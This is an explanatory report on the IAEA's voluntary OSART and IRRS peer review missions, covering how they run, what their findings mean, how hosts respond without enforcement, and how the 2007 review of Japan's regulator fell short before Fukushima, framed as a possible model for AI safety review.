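# IAEA Peer Review Missions (OSART and IRRS) as a Model for AI Safety Review

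## What the IAEA's voluntary safety reviews are

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is the intergovernmental organisation through which states cooperate on the peaceful use of nuclear technology. It offers its member states peer review missions, in which practitioners from other countries visit the host, compare its practice with an agreed standard and then give advice. The host has to request the visit, and the visitors have no power to compel it to do anything afterwards.

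A reactor's safety depends chiefly on its operator and its regulator, and two of these services review them. The Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) examines how a company runs a nuclear power plant. The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines a country's nuclear and radiation safety regulator and the laws it works under.

An OSART mission to South Korea in November 2026 was fairly typical. Experts from eight countries, including China and the United States, spent 16 days at unit 2 of the Shin Kori plant, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026). They identified several practices for other plants to copy, including a virtual system in which field and control-room operators train together. They also recommended that the plant strengthen its industrial safety arrangements and do more to stop radioactive contamination from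 spreading. The South Korean government had requested the review, which could not lead to a fine or a shutdown order. The government was to receive the final report within three months.

### Safeguards and safety

The agency is much better known for its safeguards, the treaty-based inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). As of 30 June 2025, it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. A state that shuts the inspectors out breaks a legal obligation. Most people who call for an "IAEA for AI" have this role in mind.

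OSART and IRRS are part of the IAEA's other role, safety, in which it mostly advises. The IAEA describes safety as a national responsibility, with oversight falling to each country's own regulator. A government can request an independent view from abroad.

The agency's safeguards and safety roles both come from Article III of its statute. The agency may apply safeguards to a state's own nuclear activities "at the request of a State" (IAEA, 2026), and the same condition applies to its safety standards. Safeguards inspections later became mandatory for states without nuclear weapons that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. No treaty of similar reach makes the agency's safety standards mandatory. The closest is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose parties meet to review one another's national reports.

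### The safety standards

A peer review needs something to compare the host with, and for both services that is the IAEA safety standards. In IAEA's *IRRS home*, the web page of the regulatory review service, the agency sorts them into three layers:

- **Safety Fundamentals** set out the basic objective, which is to protect people and the environment from the harmful effects of ionizing radiation, and the principles that follow from it.
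- **Safety Requirements** state the conditions that an operator, regulator or government has to meet in order to achieve that protection.
- **Safety Guides** recommend ways of meeting the requirements, drawing on good practice in different countries.

The IAEA safety standards become more specific at each lower layer. One volume of requirements covers the commissioning and operation of nuclear power plants in general, while a guide in the bottom layer covers only the chemistry programme of water-cooled plants. The central text for regulators is GSR Part 1, a volume of requirements on the governmental, legal and regulatory framework for safety.

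The layers also determine what a mission's findings mean. In an IRRS report, a recommendation means that the host falls short of the requirements, while a suggestion proposes an improvement based on the guides even though the host breaches no requirement. Teams also record good practices, which are things the host does well enough that others might copy them.

Member states help write the IAEA's safety standards. A Commission on Safety Standards oversees them, and five committees cover nuclear installations, radiation, transport, waste and emergencies. All member states may attend the committees' meetings, as the Director General noted in the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). The agency updates the standards continually. In the year to June 2025 it published five Safety Guides and was revising several other standards, partly to take account of small modular reactors. Reviewers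 therefore judge a host country against standards that its own officials had the chance to shape. This probably makes the standards easier to accept, but it may also move them towards what most members will agree to.

The standards do not bind a state in its own nuclear activities, even though they use the word "requirements". According to the preface to IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the agency applies the standards to its own operations and to those it assists, and to other operations only at the request of the parties to a joint arrangement or of the state concerned. Many countries build the standards into their national rules, but in those cases national law binds the operator and a national regulator enforces it.

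### Neither an inspection nor an audit

The agency tends to distinguish its peer reviews from inspections and audits. In its guidance for OSART hosts, IAEA (2023) describes the mission as a technical exchange at the working level and "neither a regulatory inspection nor audit against national codes and standards". The 2007 report has similar wording for IRRS: "neither an inspection nor an audit but is a mutual learning mechanism".

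A peer review team enters with the host's permission and produces a report, whereas an inspector acts for an authority that can demand entry, record a violation and order the operator to correct it. The host country's authorities alone decide whether to carry out any of the team's findings, according to IAEA (2002), the guidelines for an earlier service that reviewed regulators.

The reviews are harder to distinguish from audits. Auditors check an organisation against a fixed set of rules and state whether it complies. An OSART team leaves checks against national law to the regulator, but it ties each recommendation and suggestion to the relevant requirement in the IAEA standards, much as an auditor would. Under the 2002 guidelines, reviewers "can, and should, be judgmental" when they measure a regulator against international standards and good practice elsewhere.

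Unlike an audit, a peer review gives no overall verdict. The 2002 guidelines explain why. A country with its own reactor designers, several designs and many operating plants will regulate differently from a country with one imported reactor, and there is no absolute measure for deciding whether either approach is right. Each state is also responsible for safety on its own territory. The agency therefore thought it "neither realistic nor proper" for an international group to pass absolute judgment on a national regulator. The 2007 report also warns that the number of recommendations in an IRRS report does not measure a regulator's standing, and that readers should not compare these numbers between countries.

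This restraint limits what outsiders can learn from a mission report. The report identifies gaps that experienced reviewers found, but it does not grade the plant or regulator or certify that either is safe. A government or company that cites a favorable report as a safety certificate is overstating what the team concluded.

The reviewers are peers in a fairly literal sense, since they do similar work in their home countries. OSART reviewers need at least ten years in the nuclear field, including five in a supervisory position, and no one on the team may be a national of the host country. IRRS teams consist mainly of experienced regulators. Reviewers also take ideas home with them, which the agency counts among the aims of a mission.

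### Origins and numbers

The agency created OSART in 1982, three years after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania and four years before Chernobyl. IAEA's brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* describes a period when several plants were starting up and the industry was coming to recognise how much depended on how operators ran them. Sound design and construction are not enough if management, training or procedures are poor. The first team went to South Korea's Kori plant in August 1983, and the mission of November 2026 returned to the same site.

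The IAEA had carried out 218 OSART missions in 37 countries by the programme's 40th anniversary, and it has carried out more since. The programme averaged nearly six missions a year over its first 30 years, reaching 174 by June 2013 (IAEA, 2013), and between four and five a year over the following decade. This slowdown seems at odds with the agency's statement that the Fukushima accident of 2011 led states to request missions more often, though the pandemic may explain part of it. The agency's total also includes a number of special missions to Soviet-designed reactors in the early years.

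Because hosts volunteer, the missions have not fallen evenly across the world's reactors. The brochure has a table of missions by country up to May 2022, when the total was 213:

| Host country | OSART missions, 1983 to May 2022 |
|---|---|
| France | 34 |
| Ukraine | 14 |
| China | 13 |
| Russia | 12 |
| United States | 9 |
| Japan | 6 |
| South Korea | 6 |
| India | 1 |

The United States has the largest reactor fleet in the world but had hosted only about a quarter as many missions as France. South Korea, which hosted the first mission, had received none since 2007. Because missions are voluntary, Lydie Evrard, then head of the agency's safety department, could do little more than encourage countries to host them. In the foreword to the brochure, she encouraged those that had not hosted one in recent years to do so.

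Reviews of regulators began in 1989 with the International Regulatory Review Team, for which the agency wrote the 2002 guidelines. The agency added separate reviews for radiation safety infrastructure, the transport of radioactive material and emergency preparedness. These services overlapped because they all had to examine a country's laws and how its regulator worked. In 2006 the agency combined them in IRRS, though it also still offers the emergency review on its own. France hosted the first full-scope IRRS mission that year.

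From 2006 to 2024 the agency conducted 149 IRRS missions. The figure probably includes follow-up missions, because the agency counts them as missions in its analysis of 2018 to 2022. These later, smaller visits check what a host has done about each finding. Missions have continued since then. Lithuania hosted one from 18 to 29 May 2026, according to *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*, from its nuclear regulator, VATESI.

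Lithuania, like other EU member states, is not entirely free to choose whether to invite a mission. Article 8e of the EU's amended Nuclear Safety Directive places obligations on member states that IRRS missions help them meet, and the EU has paid part of the programme's costs. The law that binds the host can therefore give a voluntary international service some legal backing without giving the visiting team any power.

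### Who can host a mission

Nuclear power plants can request an OSART review at most stages of their lives, although teams usually don't visit during the first year of commercial operation. The agency offers new plants a pre-operational mission, ideally three to six months before the operator loads the first fuel, when staff and procedures are in place and there is still time to make corrections. Closely related organisations, such as large maintenance contractors, can also request a review.

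A corporate OSART mission goes to the headquarters of the company that owns or operates the plants. It covers subjects that include corporate management, procurement, staffing and the company's independent internal oversight. A plant manager may have little control over these, so a review of the plant alone could find a problem but miss its cause. Corporate missions have been far rarer than plant reviews. When the Russian operator Rosenergoatom hosted one, its director general said that only two companies had done so before, ČEZ in the Czech Republic and EDF in France, according to Rosatom's *OSART mission confirms safety commitment at Rosenergoatom*.

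IRRS missions review the government side, and a country can request one without having a nuclear power plant, because hospitals and factories also use radiation sources that need regulating. A full-scope mission covers ten core modules, including legislation, the regulator's management, licensing, inspection, enforcement and emergency preparedness. A state may ask the agency to leave out certain bodies or activities, but it should justify the exclusion, and the mission then counts as limited in scope.

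The IAEA has also hosted an IRRS mission itself. The agency uses radiation in its laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco, and an internal regulator on its own staff oversees that use. At the request of Director General Rafael Mariano Grossi, an IRRS team reviewed this arrangement from 30 September to 9 October 2024 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*, 2024). It was the first IRRS mission to an organisation that does not belong to a single state. Ten senior regulators from ten countries took part, along with two IAEA staff members and an observer from Austria.

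Because agency staff sat on the team reviewing the agency, the team's independence is open to question. The team found the system well established but still told the IAEA to consider formal arrangements to secure the regulator's independence and to review whether the regulator had enough people and money. It also proposed that the agency consider rating events at its laboratories on the international scale for nuclear incidents, and report those at Level 2 and above to member states. The legal background to these findings differs from that of a national regulator's review, because the IAEA is the only host whose own operations come under the safety standards without a request.

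## How a mission runs, from request to follow-up

OSART missions to nuclear power plants follow the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), and IRRS missions to regulators follow its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018). Both go through the same steps, but an IRRS mission has a longer lead time because the host has more to prepare. The usual timings below come from the IAEA's 2023 guidance for OSART hosts, *Preparing for an OSART mission*, and its web page on IRRS.

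| Step | OSART | IRRS |
|---|---|---|
| Formal request | 18 to 24 months before the mission | 2 to 3 years before |
| Preparatory meeting | 12 to 18 months before | 6 to 9 months before |
| Host sends its documents to the team | At least 1 month before | 2 months before |
| Work in the host country | About 3 weeks | 9 to 15 days |
| Follow-up mission | 12 to 18 months after | 2 to 4 years after |

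### Request and scope

A state requests an OSART mission in a letter to the head of the IAEA's safety department. The host side usually pays for the review. The plant, the company that owns it or the national regulator must formally commit to paying, though an IAEA fund can help eligible countries.

An IRRS request has to come from the government, but if the agency believes a country would benefit from a mission, it may send a recommendation to consider requesting one, with a draft proposal attached.

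For OSART, the team leader and deputy leader travel to the plant to agree the scope with its managers. They also run a seminar on the review method, so that staff know how the team will work and can use the same techniques on themselves. An operating plant normally gets a review in ten areas:

- leadership and management for safety
- training and qualification
- operations
- maintenance
- technical support
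- operating experience feedback (how the plant learns from events at its own and other sites)
- radiation protection
- chemistry
- emergency preparedness and response
- accident management

Four more areas are available for particular cases, such as a plant that plans to run beyond its original lifetime or one that is about to close. The host can ask the agency to tailor the list, which gives the host some control over where the team looks. Security is out of scope, but reviewers who come across a security problem can raise it with the plant manager.

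The scope of an IRRS mission is divided into modules. Modules 1 to 4 cover what every country needs at national level, however few facilities it has. Modules 5 to 9 each cover one of a regulator's core tasks: authorising facilities and activities, reviewing and assessing their safety, inspecting them, enforcing the rules, and writing regulations and guides. The team examines how the regulator carries out these tasks across everything it oversees, from power reactors to medical radiation. Module 10 covers emergencies.

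A country can supplement these ten core modules with module 11, on the interface between safety and security, or module 12, for countries starting a nuclear power programme.

### The host reviews itself first

A plant sends the OSART team an advance information package describing its organisation, current practices and safety performance indicators. It also assesses itself against the IAEA safety standards and may include the results in the package.

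A plant that finds a gap in this way can declare it as a "self-identified issue". Under the IAEA's *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022), the companion manual for reviews of company headquarters, the host sets out the problem, its causes and a plan for fixing it. If the team agrees that the problem is real and the host's effort to fix it is reasonable, it records the issue as self-identified and gives the host credit for acting. This probably makes hosts more willing to disclose problems, since the alternative is that the team finds the same gap and writes a recommendation about it.

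The IRRS self-assessment takes much more work, usually over more than nine months. The IAEA supplies a method and software called SARIS (Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety), with a set of questions for each module. Officials answer the questions and attach documents as evidence. They then compare the answers with the safety requirements and write an initial action plan to address the gaps. The reviewers receive all of this in English before they travel, and part of their job on site is to verify it.

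### The team

An OSART team has up to 16 outside experts, a leader and deputy leader from the IAEA's staff, and up to three observers, who typically come from plants expecting their own mission. The experts change for every mission, and none may come from the host country.

The agency has not always kept to its rule that team members have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to EPZ*, on a 2014 review of the Dutch plant at Borssele, lists six years of experience for the expert on technical support and nine for the expert on operating experience. The whole team had about 370 years combined. Either the agency has tightened its rule since then or it allows exceptions.

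IRRS teams typically have 12 to 21 experts. A senior regulator leads the team, and an IAEA official coordinates it. At least half of the reviewers should have taken part in an earlier IRRS mission, as reviewers or on the host's side. The coordinator chooses the reviewers in consultation with the host, which is meant to prevent conflicts of interest but also gives the host some say in who reviews it. The IAEA calls recruitment a continuous challenge because it has to find so many leaders and experts every year.

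The IAEA scales its teams to the complexity of what they review. The 2025 mission to China, which had 59 reactors in operation and 32 under construction, was one of the larger ones. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the 24-member team consisted of 20 senior regulatory experts from 17 countries and four IAEA staff, joined by an observer from Japan. Mark Foy, a former chief executive and chief nuclear inspector of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, led the team. The experts came from countries with large reactor fleets, including the United States, France and Russia, and from some with no nuclear power, such as Denmark and Singapore.

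### Work on site

An OSART mission opens with a day of training for the team. The next day, the reviewers meet the plant's senior managers and tour the site in groups. Each reviewer then works with a counterpart, often a senior plant official, who is responsible for the same area. The reviewers read documents, interview staff, observe work and discuss their tentative conclusions with the other experts. They generally spend more than half of the review period in the field, according to the IAEA's 2022 brochure. There they can see whether staff follow the written procedures.

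Interviews and observations start at eight each working day, reviewers write up their notes at four, and the whole team meets from five to six to compare facts and concerns. Another senior member of the plant's staff, the "host plant peer", takes part in the team's meetings and helps clear up misunderstandings. The counterparts check that reviewers have understood what they saw and that it was typical of how the plant does the job. The team leader briefs the plant manager every day.

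By the end, little in the findings should surprise the plant, which has had many chances to argue against them. The IAEA's code of conduct for corporate missions states that team members "do not back down on issues if faced with inappropriate counterpart defensiveness".

IRRS reviewers also read documents and interview people, but they observe the regulator at work. They go with its inspectors to the facilities it oversees and review how the inspectors conduct an inspection, not the facility itself. In China the team observed oversight at a nuclear power plant, a research reactor, a fuel cycle facility, a radiation source facility, a waste facility, a transport facility and a hospital. It also met senior officials from the atomic energy, energy and health authorities, whose work overlaps with the regulator's.

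Alongside the technical review, senior regulators from both sides hold policy discussions on difficult questions where the host wants to hear how other countries have managed. The host picks the topics, and the IAEA may propose others. The two topics for China's mission were how the rapid development of AI affects regulation and how to staff a regulator when the number of reactors is growing quickly. Foy said that China would have to recruit and train a significant number of additional regulatory professionals.

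### From observation to finding

OSART reviewers build findings from small facts. A reviewer groups similar facts, then writes one sentence stating the underlying problem and another on how it could affect safety. The counterpart has to agree that the facts are right, and at least one fact should concern actual performance, so that the finding doesn't rest entirely on gaps in paperwork. The IAEA's corporate guidelines describe this method in the most detail, and the brochure on plant missions outlines the same approach.

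The reviewer then rewrites the problem statement as a recommendation or suggestion, describing what the host should achieve and leaving the method to the host. Recommendations use "should" and suggestions use "should consider."

At Borssele in September 2014, one set of facts concerned temporary modifications, which are changes to plant equipment that the operator intends to reverse or make permanent later. Among other things, the team observed that:

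- the plant set no limit on how many temporary modifications it could have, or on how often it could extend one;
- the technical support department reviewed them only at its own discretion, and no process alerted it to new ones before staff put them in place;
- the operations manager decided on extensions without any further technical review;
- maintenance technicians usually initiated these changes, but one technician had never read the procedure for them;
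- one modification was in the database with too little information for anyone to find it in the plant.

The team concluded that the plant did not adequately review, approve or control temporary modifications, and that one could therefore unintentionally harm nuclear safety. It recommended a process to control them. Below the recommendation, it quoted the relevant paragraphs of the IAEA safety standards, including a requirement that temporary modifications be "limited in time and number".

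Every OSART recommendation needs a citation of this kind. The reviewers at Borssele came from ten countries, and without a common reference each could have recommended whatever was normal at home. The citation also lets the host look up the paragraph and dispute the claim that it falls short of the standard. The agency has become stricter about what a recommendation can rest on. Under the definitions used at Borssele, it could rest on the standards or on "proven, good international practices". The corporate guidelines of 2022 allow only the standards, and rule out even the agency's own technical reports as a basis for a finding.

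The line between a recommendation and a suggestion is less firm than the definitions imply, because it depends partly on the team's judgment of how serious a gap is. A suggestion is supposed to concern an improvement where the host already conforms, yet OSART teams cite requirements for suggestions too. At Borssele, the team also found that the plant did not adequately analyse the results of its maintenance, tests and inspections, which could let safety equipment deteriorate unnoticed. The team cited a requirement that plants "shall" have such programmes, but it made only a suggestion.

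A good practice must be new, have a proven benefit, be usable at other plants and not contradict any of the team's findings. Hosts normally point out candidates to the team. Two weaker categories are the "encouragement", which is advice on a point too minor for a suggestion, and the "good performance", which is something that works well but that other plants may not need to copy.

IRRS teams sort their findings in much the same way. In China, the good practices included the regulator's use of AI-based tools in decision-making, safety oversight and knowledge management. The team's recommendations and suggestions included that China clarify how the authorities would protect people in a nuclear or radiological emergency, document how the regulator develops its inspection plans, and improve how it keeps its rules and guides in line with the latest IAEA standards.

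### The report and who may read it

On the last day of an OSART mission, the reviewers present their findings to the plant, and the team leader gives the plant manager a copy of the team's technical notes, which remain restricted. The leader uses the notes to write the official report, and the plant and the national regulator can comment before it is final.

At first only the IAEA, the operating company and the regulator receive the report. The IAEA lifts this restriction after 90 days unless the host country asks it not to, as the agency's *What happens after an OSART mission?* explains. Many hosts post the full report on their own websites.

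A host that objects to the release of its report also withholds the findings from other plants that may have the same problems. The agency maintains a database of OSART results going back to 1991 and shares it on request with the nuclear industry, but the database includes only missions whose reports are no longer restricted.

An IRRS team leaves a preliminary report with the host country at the end of the mission. The country checks it for factual errors, but the findings don't usually change at this stage. The IAEA aims to finish the final version within two months of receiving the country's comments, and it encourages countries to publish the report. China has said it will, and Britain has published the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024).

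### The follow-up mission

About four people return for an OSART follow-up, including the leader and deputy leader. Before they arrive, the plant writes a response to each finding, covering its causes and what the plant has done about it. The team checks these responses through interviews, documents and visits to the field. It then agrees on a grade for each finding. The plant has no part in awarding the grades, and nor does its regulator. There are three:

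- "Issue resolved" means that the plant has dealt with the root cause, and has not merely corrected the examples the team found.
- "Satisfactory progress to date" means that the plant has found the root cause and done enough for the team to be highly confident that it will resolve the issue in a reasonable time.
- "Insufficient progress to date" means that the plant's actions and plans don't justify that confidence. It includes cases where the plant has done nothing.

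The team can also withdraw a finding that was wrong or no longer applies. The team is more lenient with suggestions. Under the definitions used at Borssele, a plant could reject one and still receive "issue resolved" if the follow-up team accepted its reasons.

Poor grades at follow-up have few consequences. If a corporate mission made ten or more findings and more than half show insufficient progress, the IAEA recommends that the country invite another follow-up a year later.

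IRRS follow-ups come later than OSART follow-ups, and the IAEA counts findings as closed or open. The longer wait makes sense because many of the findings that stay open need a new law or a larger budget for the regulator. A country can also ask for an extended follow-up that covers topics the original mission left out.

Borssele had its follow-up in two stages, in December 2016 and November 2017. By the first visit, the plant had worked out why its control of temporary modifications was weak. It had treated them like routine deviations in the plant's status, such as a changed alignment, and recorded both in an operations department database, and nobody was handling them as changes to the plant's configuration.

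The plant separated the two and put temporary modifications through the same process as permanent ones. The technical support department had to review each one before staff put it in place, and kept someone on call for urgent cases. The plant also introduced time limits and a weekly check on whether several small deviations together made the plant less safe. The follow-up team confirmed these changes and graded the issue as resolved, though it noted that the plant did not yet formally record the conclusions of the weekly check.

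That seems fair, but the suggestion about analysing maintenance and test results got the same grade on weaker grounds. The plant had completed a pilot on one emergency power system and still had to extend the programme to the others in 2017. Under the definitions in the IAEA's report, a suggestion whose action plan is not yet fully implemented should receive "satisfactory progress". The team chose "issue resolved" because it had full confidence in the outcome.

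The agency prefers to send back original team members for consistency, and the reviewer who covered technical support in 2016 had led the 2014 mission. Returning reviewers may be inclined to see success because they are assessing the results of their own advice.

At the first stage, the team graded 19 findings. It judged 14 resolved and found satisfactory progress on the other five. After the second stage, 38 months after the original mission, 29 of the 30 findings were resolved, including all 22 recommendations. The plant had made satisfactory progress on the remaining finding, a suggestion on severe accident management, and expected to finish revising its guidelines in that area by mid-2018.

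## Why hosts act without enforcement, and where this has failed

Borssele's operator resolved 29 of the 30 findings from its mission, although the IAEA could not order it to fix any of them. Several pressures can lead hosts to act on findings without enforcement.

### What moves a host to act

Hosts do some of the work before the team arrives. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) began preparing in January 2025 for an IRRS mission a year later. Colleagues who knew the safety standards well checked each division's draft self-assessment answers, and senior staff helped shape the action plan. In a self-evaluation, the NRA credited its internal briefings and study sessions with keeping staff aware of the importance of safety.

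The action plan is better evidence than the self-praise. It committed the NRA to wider use of the "graded approach", matching regulatory effort to the size of the risk, and the IRRS team later recommended the same. A host can easily accept a finding it has already reached itself. This also makes it hard to say how much of the later improvement is due to the team.

The follow-up mission then gives the host a deadline. World Nuclear News' *IAEA sees commitment to safety at Kansai's Mihama unit 3* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an IAEA team completed a review of how unit 3 of Japan's Mihama plant had responded to a 2024 mission on its long-term operation. Managers who expect such a visit know they will have to explain their response to each finding to people who understand the work.

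Publishing the report adds to the pressure on the host to act. The IAEA sent Japan its latest IRRS report on 6 May 2026, and the regulator had posted it by 13 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). While the final report was still pending, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the agency had observed "a highly independent regulator with clear leadership" and that Japan had started to act on the team's advice. A government that quotes a mission's praise will find it awkward to ignore the criticism, though it can still choose which to publicise.

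Hosts also care what their peers think. The heads of nuclear regulators are a small group, and those of nine countries, including Japan, have met every year since 1997 in the International Nuclear Regulators Association. André-Claude Lacoste, who led the 2007 IRRS mission to Japan, was head of the French regulator, which had hosted the first full-scope IRRS mission the year before. Advice is probably easier to accept from someone whose own agency has just been reviewed. But reviewers who know their hosts may be reluctant to embarrass them.

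The last pressure is legal, and it works much better on power plants than on regulators. The national regulator receives the OSART report and can use its own powers to order what the team only advised. An IRRS mission's advice can't be enforced this way, because the host is the regulator. If the regulator needs new laws or more money to follow the advice, only the government or parliament can provide them.

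### Making the invitation less optional

Governments have also made it harder for a state to avoid outside review altogether. They negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety after Chernobyl, and it took effect in 1996. Parties must report on how they meet its obligations and attend review meetings, at most three years apart, where other parties question them. One obligation is to keep the regulator's functions effectively separate from those of any body that promotes nuclear energy. The treaty does not oblige anyone to host a mission, and it sets no penalty for a party whose peers find its report unconvincing.

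In September 2011, six months after the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's member states endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. The plan asked each state with nuclear power plants to host an OSART mission within three years, and all states to host regular IRRS missions, each with a follow-up within three years. It described all of this as voluntary. South Korea, which has one of the world's larger reactor fleets, hosted no OSART mission in those three years.

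The European Union's Nuclear Safety Directive of 2009, amended in 2014, requires member states to assess their regulators and national safety framework at least once every ten years and to invite an international peer review of the relevant parts. They must also report the outcome to the European Commission and to one another. If a state never invites a review, the Commission can take it to court.

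| Instrument | What binds the state | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Reporting to the other parties and attending review meetings | Hosting a mission |
| Action Plan of 2011 | Nothing | Hosting missions and follow-ups |
| EU Nuclear Safety Directive | Self-assessment, inviting a peer review every ten years and reporting the outcome | Carrying out the reviewers' recommendations |

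EU law therefore makes the visit compulsory but leaves the response to the host. A state also keeps some control over the scope, since it decides which parts of its framework are relevant.

### What the 95% figure measures

The main evidence that hosts act on OSART findings is the IAEA's analysis of 35 follow-up missions between 2012 and 2018. Plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95% of the issues by the time of the follow-up, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. Greg Rzentkowski, then the agency's director of nuclear installation safety, said the commitment found at follow-ups "illustrates just how effective OSART missions are".

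The figure is impressive but supports a narrower claim, because it combines two grades without giving the share of each. At the first stage of its follow-up, for example, Borssele would have scored 100% on the agency's measure even though about a quarter of the graded findings were still open.

The sample also favours the programme, because the plants had requested or at least agreed to the review, and an operator with no interest in outside advice would probably not have been among them. The agency that runs the programme did the analysis, and its teams, which often included members of the original team, awarded the grades. The high score shows that willing hosts usually follow advice they have accepted, but it is weak evidence of how an unwilling host would behave.

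Acting on findings does not necessarily reduce accidents, because a team can miss the weakness that matters or never visit the plant that has it. The IAEA's analysis of the Fukushima Daiichi accident lists OSART missions before 2011 to the Japanese plants at Takahama, Hamaoka, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and Mihama, but none to Fukushima Daiichi. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had hosted the mission to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2004.

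A better test would compare the safety records of plants that hosted missions with those of similar plants that did not. The results would still be hard to interpret, because the plants that volunteered may have been safer to begin with. Severe accidents are too rare for this comparison, so a study would have to rely on lesser events, which more open plants may report more often.

### Japan in 2007: a mild finding

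The best-known failure of an IAEA peer review involved Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). Japan created NISA in 2001 during a government reorganisation that also drew on the lessons of a fatal accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* describes how the government put NISA inside the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Both the agency and the ministry promoted nuclear energy, and METI's minister signed the reactor licences.

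Ten senior regulators from nine countries reviewed NISA from 25 to 30 June 2007. The team concluded that NISA met the IAEA requirement for a regulator to be "effectively independent" of organisations that promote nuclear technology. The IAEA report gives thin support for this conclusion, noting that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. The team made only a suggestion, that Japanese legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly in future.

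Other facts in the same report support the opposite conclusion. One of the two main groups of NISA staff was made up of METI recruits, who would move between the ministry's departments during their careers. An official could therefore regulate reactors for three years and then return to work for the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

The team was similarly gentle about severe accidents. It recorded that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those a plant's design assumes, because the authorities considered preventive measures sufficient. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" a systematic approach to them and called the overall system for licensing plants "sound and well guided".

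Japan had limited what the team could examine. The mission covered only nuclear power plants and left out radiation protection, and the eight areas it reviewed did not include emergency preparedness. It lasted six days, while missions now usually last nine to 15. But the narrow scope does not excuse the finding on independence, because independence was within that scope.

In 2012, an investigation commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, concluded that the nuclear industry had captured its regulators, and it called the accident man-made. The IRRS team had formed almost the opposite impression, that NISA seemed to "direct and overrule operating organizations, rather than listening to them", and it had suggested building more trust with the industry.

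Both descriptions may be partly right. NISA made many detailed technical decisions for the operators but let them decide how far to prepare for a severe accident, which was the more expensive question. Reviewers who spent a week with officials and their documents would have seen the detailed decisions much more easily than the discretion left to operators.

The IAEA revisited the matter in 2015 in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, which said that NISA, in retrospect, had evidently lacked "the requisite de jure independence", meaning independence in law. Yet the same analysis cited the 2007 mission to support the view that Japan had the organisations and systems needed to meet IAEA standards, and that the weaknesses lay in how they worked. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because a regulator that answers to the minister responsible for promoting nuclear power has a structural problem,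 however well it does its work.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety also failed to correct weaknesses in Japan's safety regulation before the Fukushima accident. Kunihisa Soda, a commissioner of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, had presided over the 2005 review meeting, and Japan attended every meeting. In its 2010 national report, Japan disclosed that its periodic safety reviews did not re-examine plant design. It also disclosed that it had no established system for bringing older plants up to newer requirements, arguing that their designs already had sufficient margin. The other parties had this report before the accident but had no power to make Japan change its practices.

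### The findings that Japan did not act on

The 2007 team was much firmer about inspections. By law, NISA's inspectors could inspect only at specified times, and in some cases their continuing access depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended, rather than just suggested, that inspectors be free to inspect a site, interview people and ask for documents at any time.

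Japan made its inspections somewhat more flexible in January 2009. Even so, the IAEA found that the law still rigidly fixed the type and frequency of inspections, and the inspectors' rights of access, when the tsunami struck in March 2011. Three of the team's suggestions had fared no better:

| Subject | What the team said in 2007 | Position at the time of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| NISA's independence | Suggestion: reflect it more clearly in law | NISA still belonged to METI |
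| Accidents beyond the design basis | Suggestion: continue developing a systematic approach | Still no regulatory requirements |
| Ten-yearly safety reviews | Suggestion: make them more focused and comprehensive, and report all conclusions to NISA | They still left out plant design and external hazards, and operators did not have to submit them |
| Inspectors' access | Recommendation: allow inspections at any time | The law still restricted access |

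The team's judgment on independence was too mild, and Japan could have followed the advice fully without moving NISA out of METI. Better reviewers might have prevented this failure. On inspections, the team identified the problem correctly and gave it the proper weight, but the government did not fix it. That required someone in Japan with the authority and the will to change the law.

Japan's IRRS mission had no follow-up before the Fukushima accident. *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021), a commentary by two Japanese nuclear experts first published in Japanese in 2011, pointed out that the government had not applied for one. France, by comparison, had its first IRRS mission in 2006 and the follow-up in 2009. Japan was not badly late by the IAEA's usual timetable, which allows up to four years, since the accident came less than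 four years after the mission. But no return visit was scheduled that would have put pressure on anyone to act.

NISA's leadership also changed too quickly for anyone to take responsibility for the findings. Its director general, Kenkichi Hirose, attended the mission's closing meeting on 30 June 2007. His successor took over that July and was replaced in July 2009. Morimoto and Sawada contrast this with the regulators of the United States, France, Finland and Sweden, whose leaders typically served for five years or more.

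Sweden's nuclear regulator is an example of one that took outside review seriously. In 1992 a relief valve opened by mistake at the Barsebäck plant, and the escaping steam tore off insulation that partly blocked the intake of an emergency cooling pump. Nobody was harmed, but no country's safety reviews had considered this possibility. The regulator had approved the plant, and its director asked the government to have an international committee examine the regulator's competence. The committee judged the regulator's work to be of high quality but found that many procedures had never been written down, so the regulator built a quality management system.

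Acting on the 2007 findings might not have prevented the Fukushima Daiichi accident. Giving inspectors free access would not have made the sea wall higher. Morimoto and Sawada doubt that even formal rules on prolonged loss of power would have prevented the accident, though they think such rules would have left operators better prepared.

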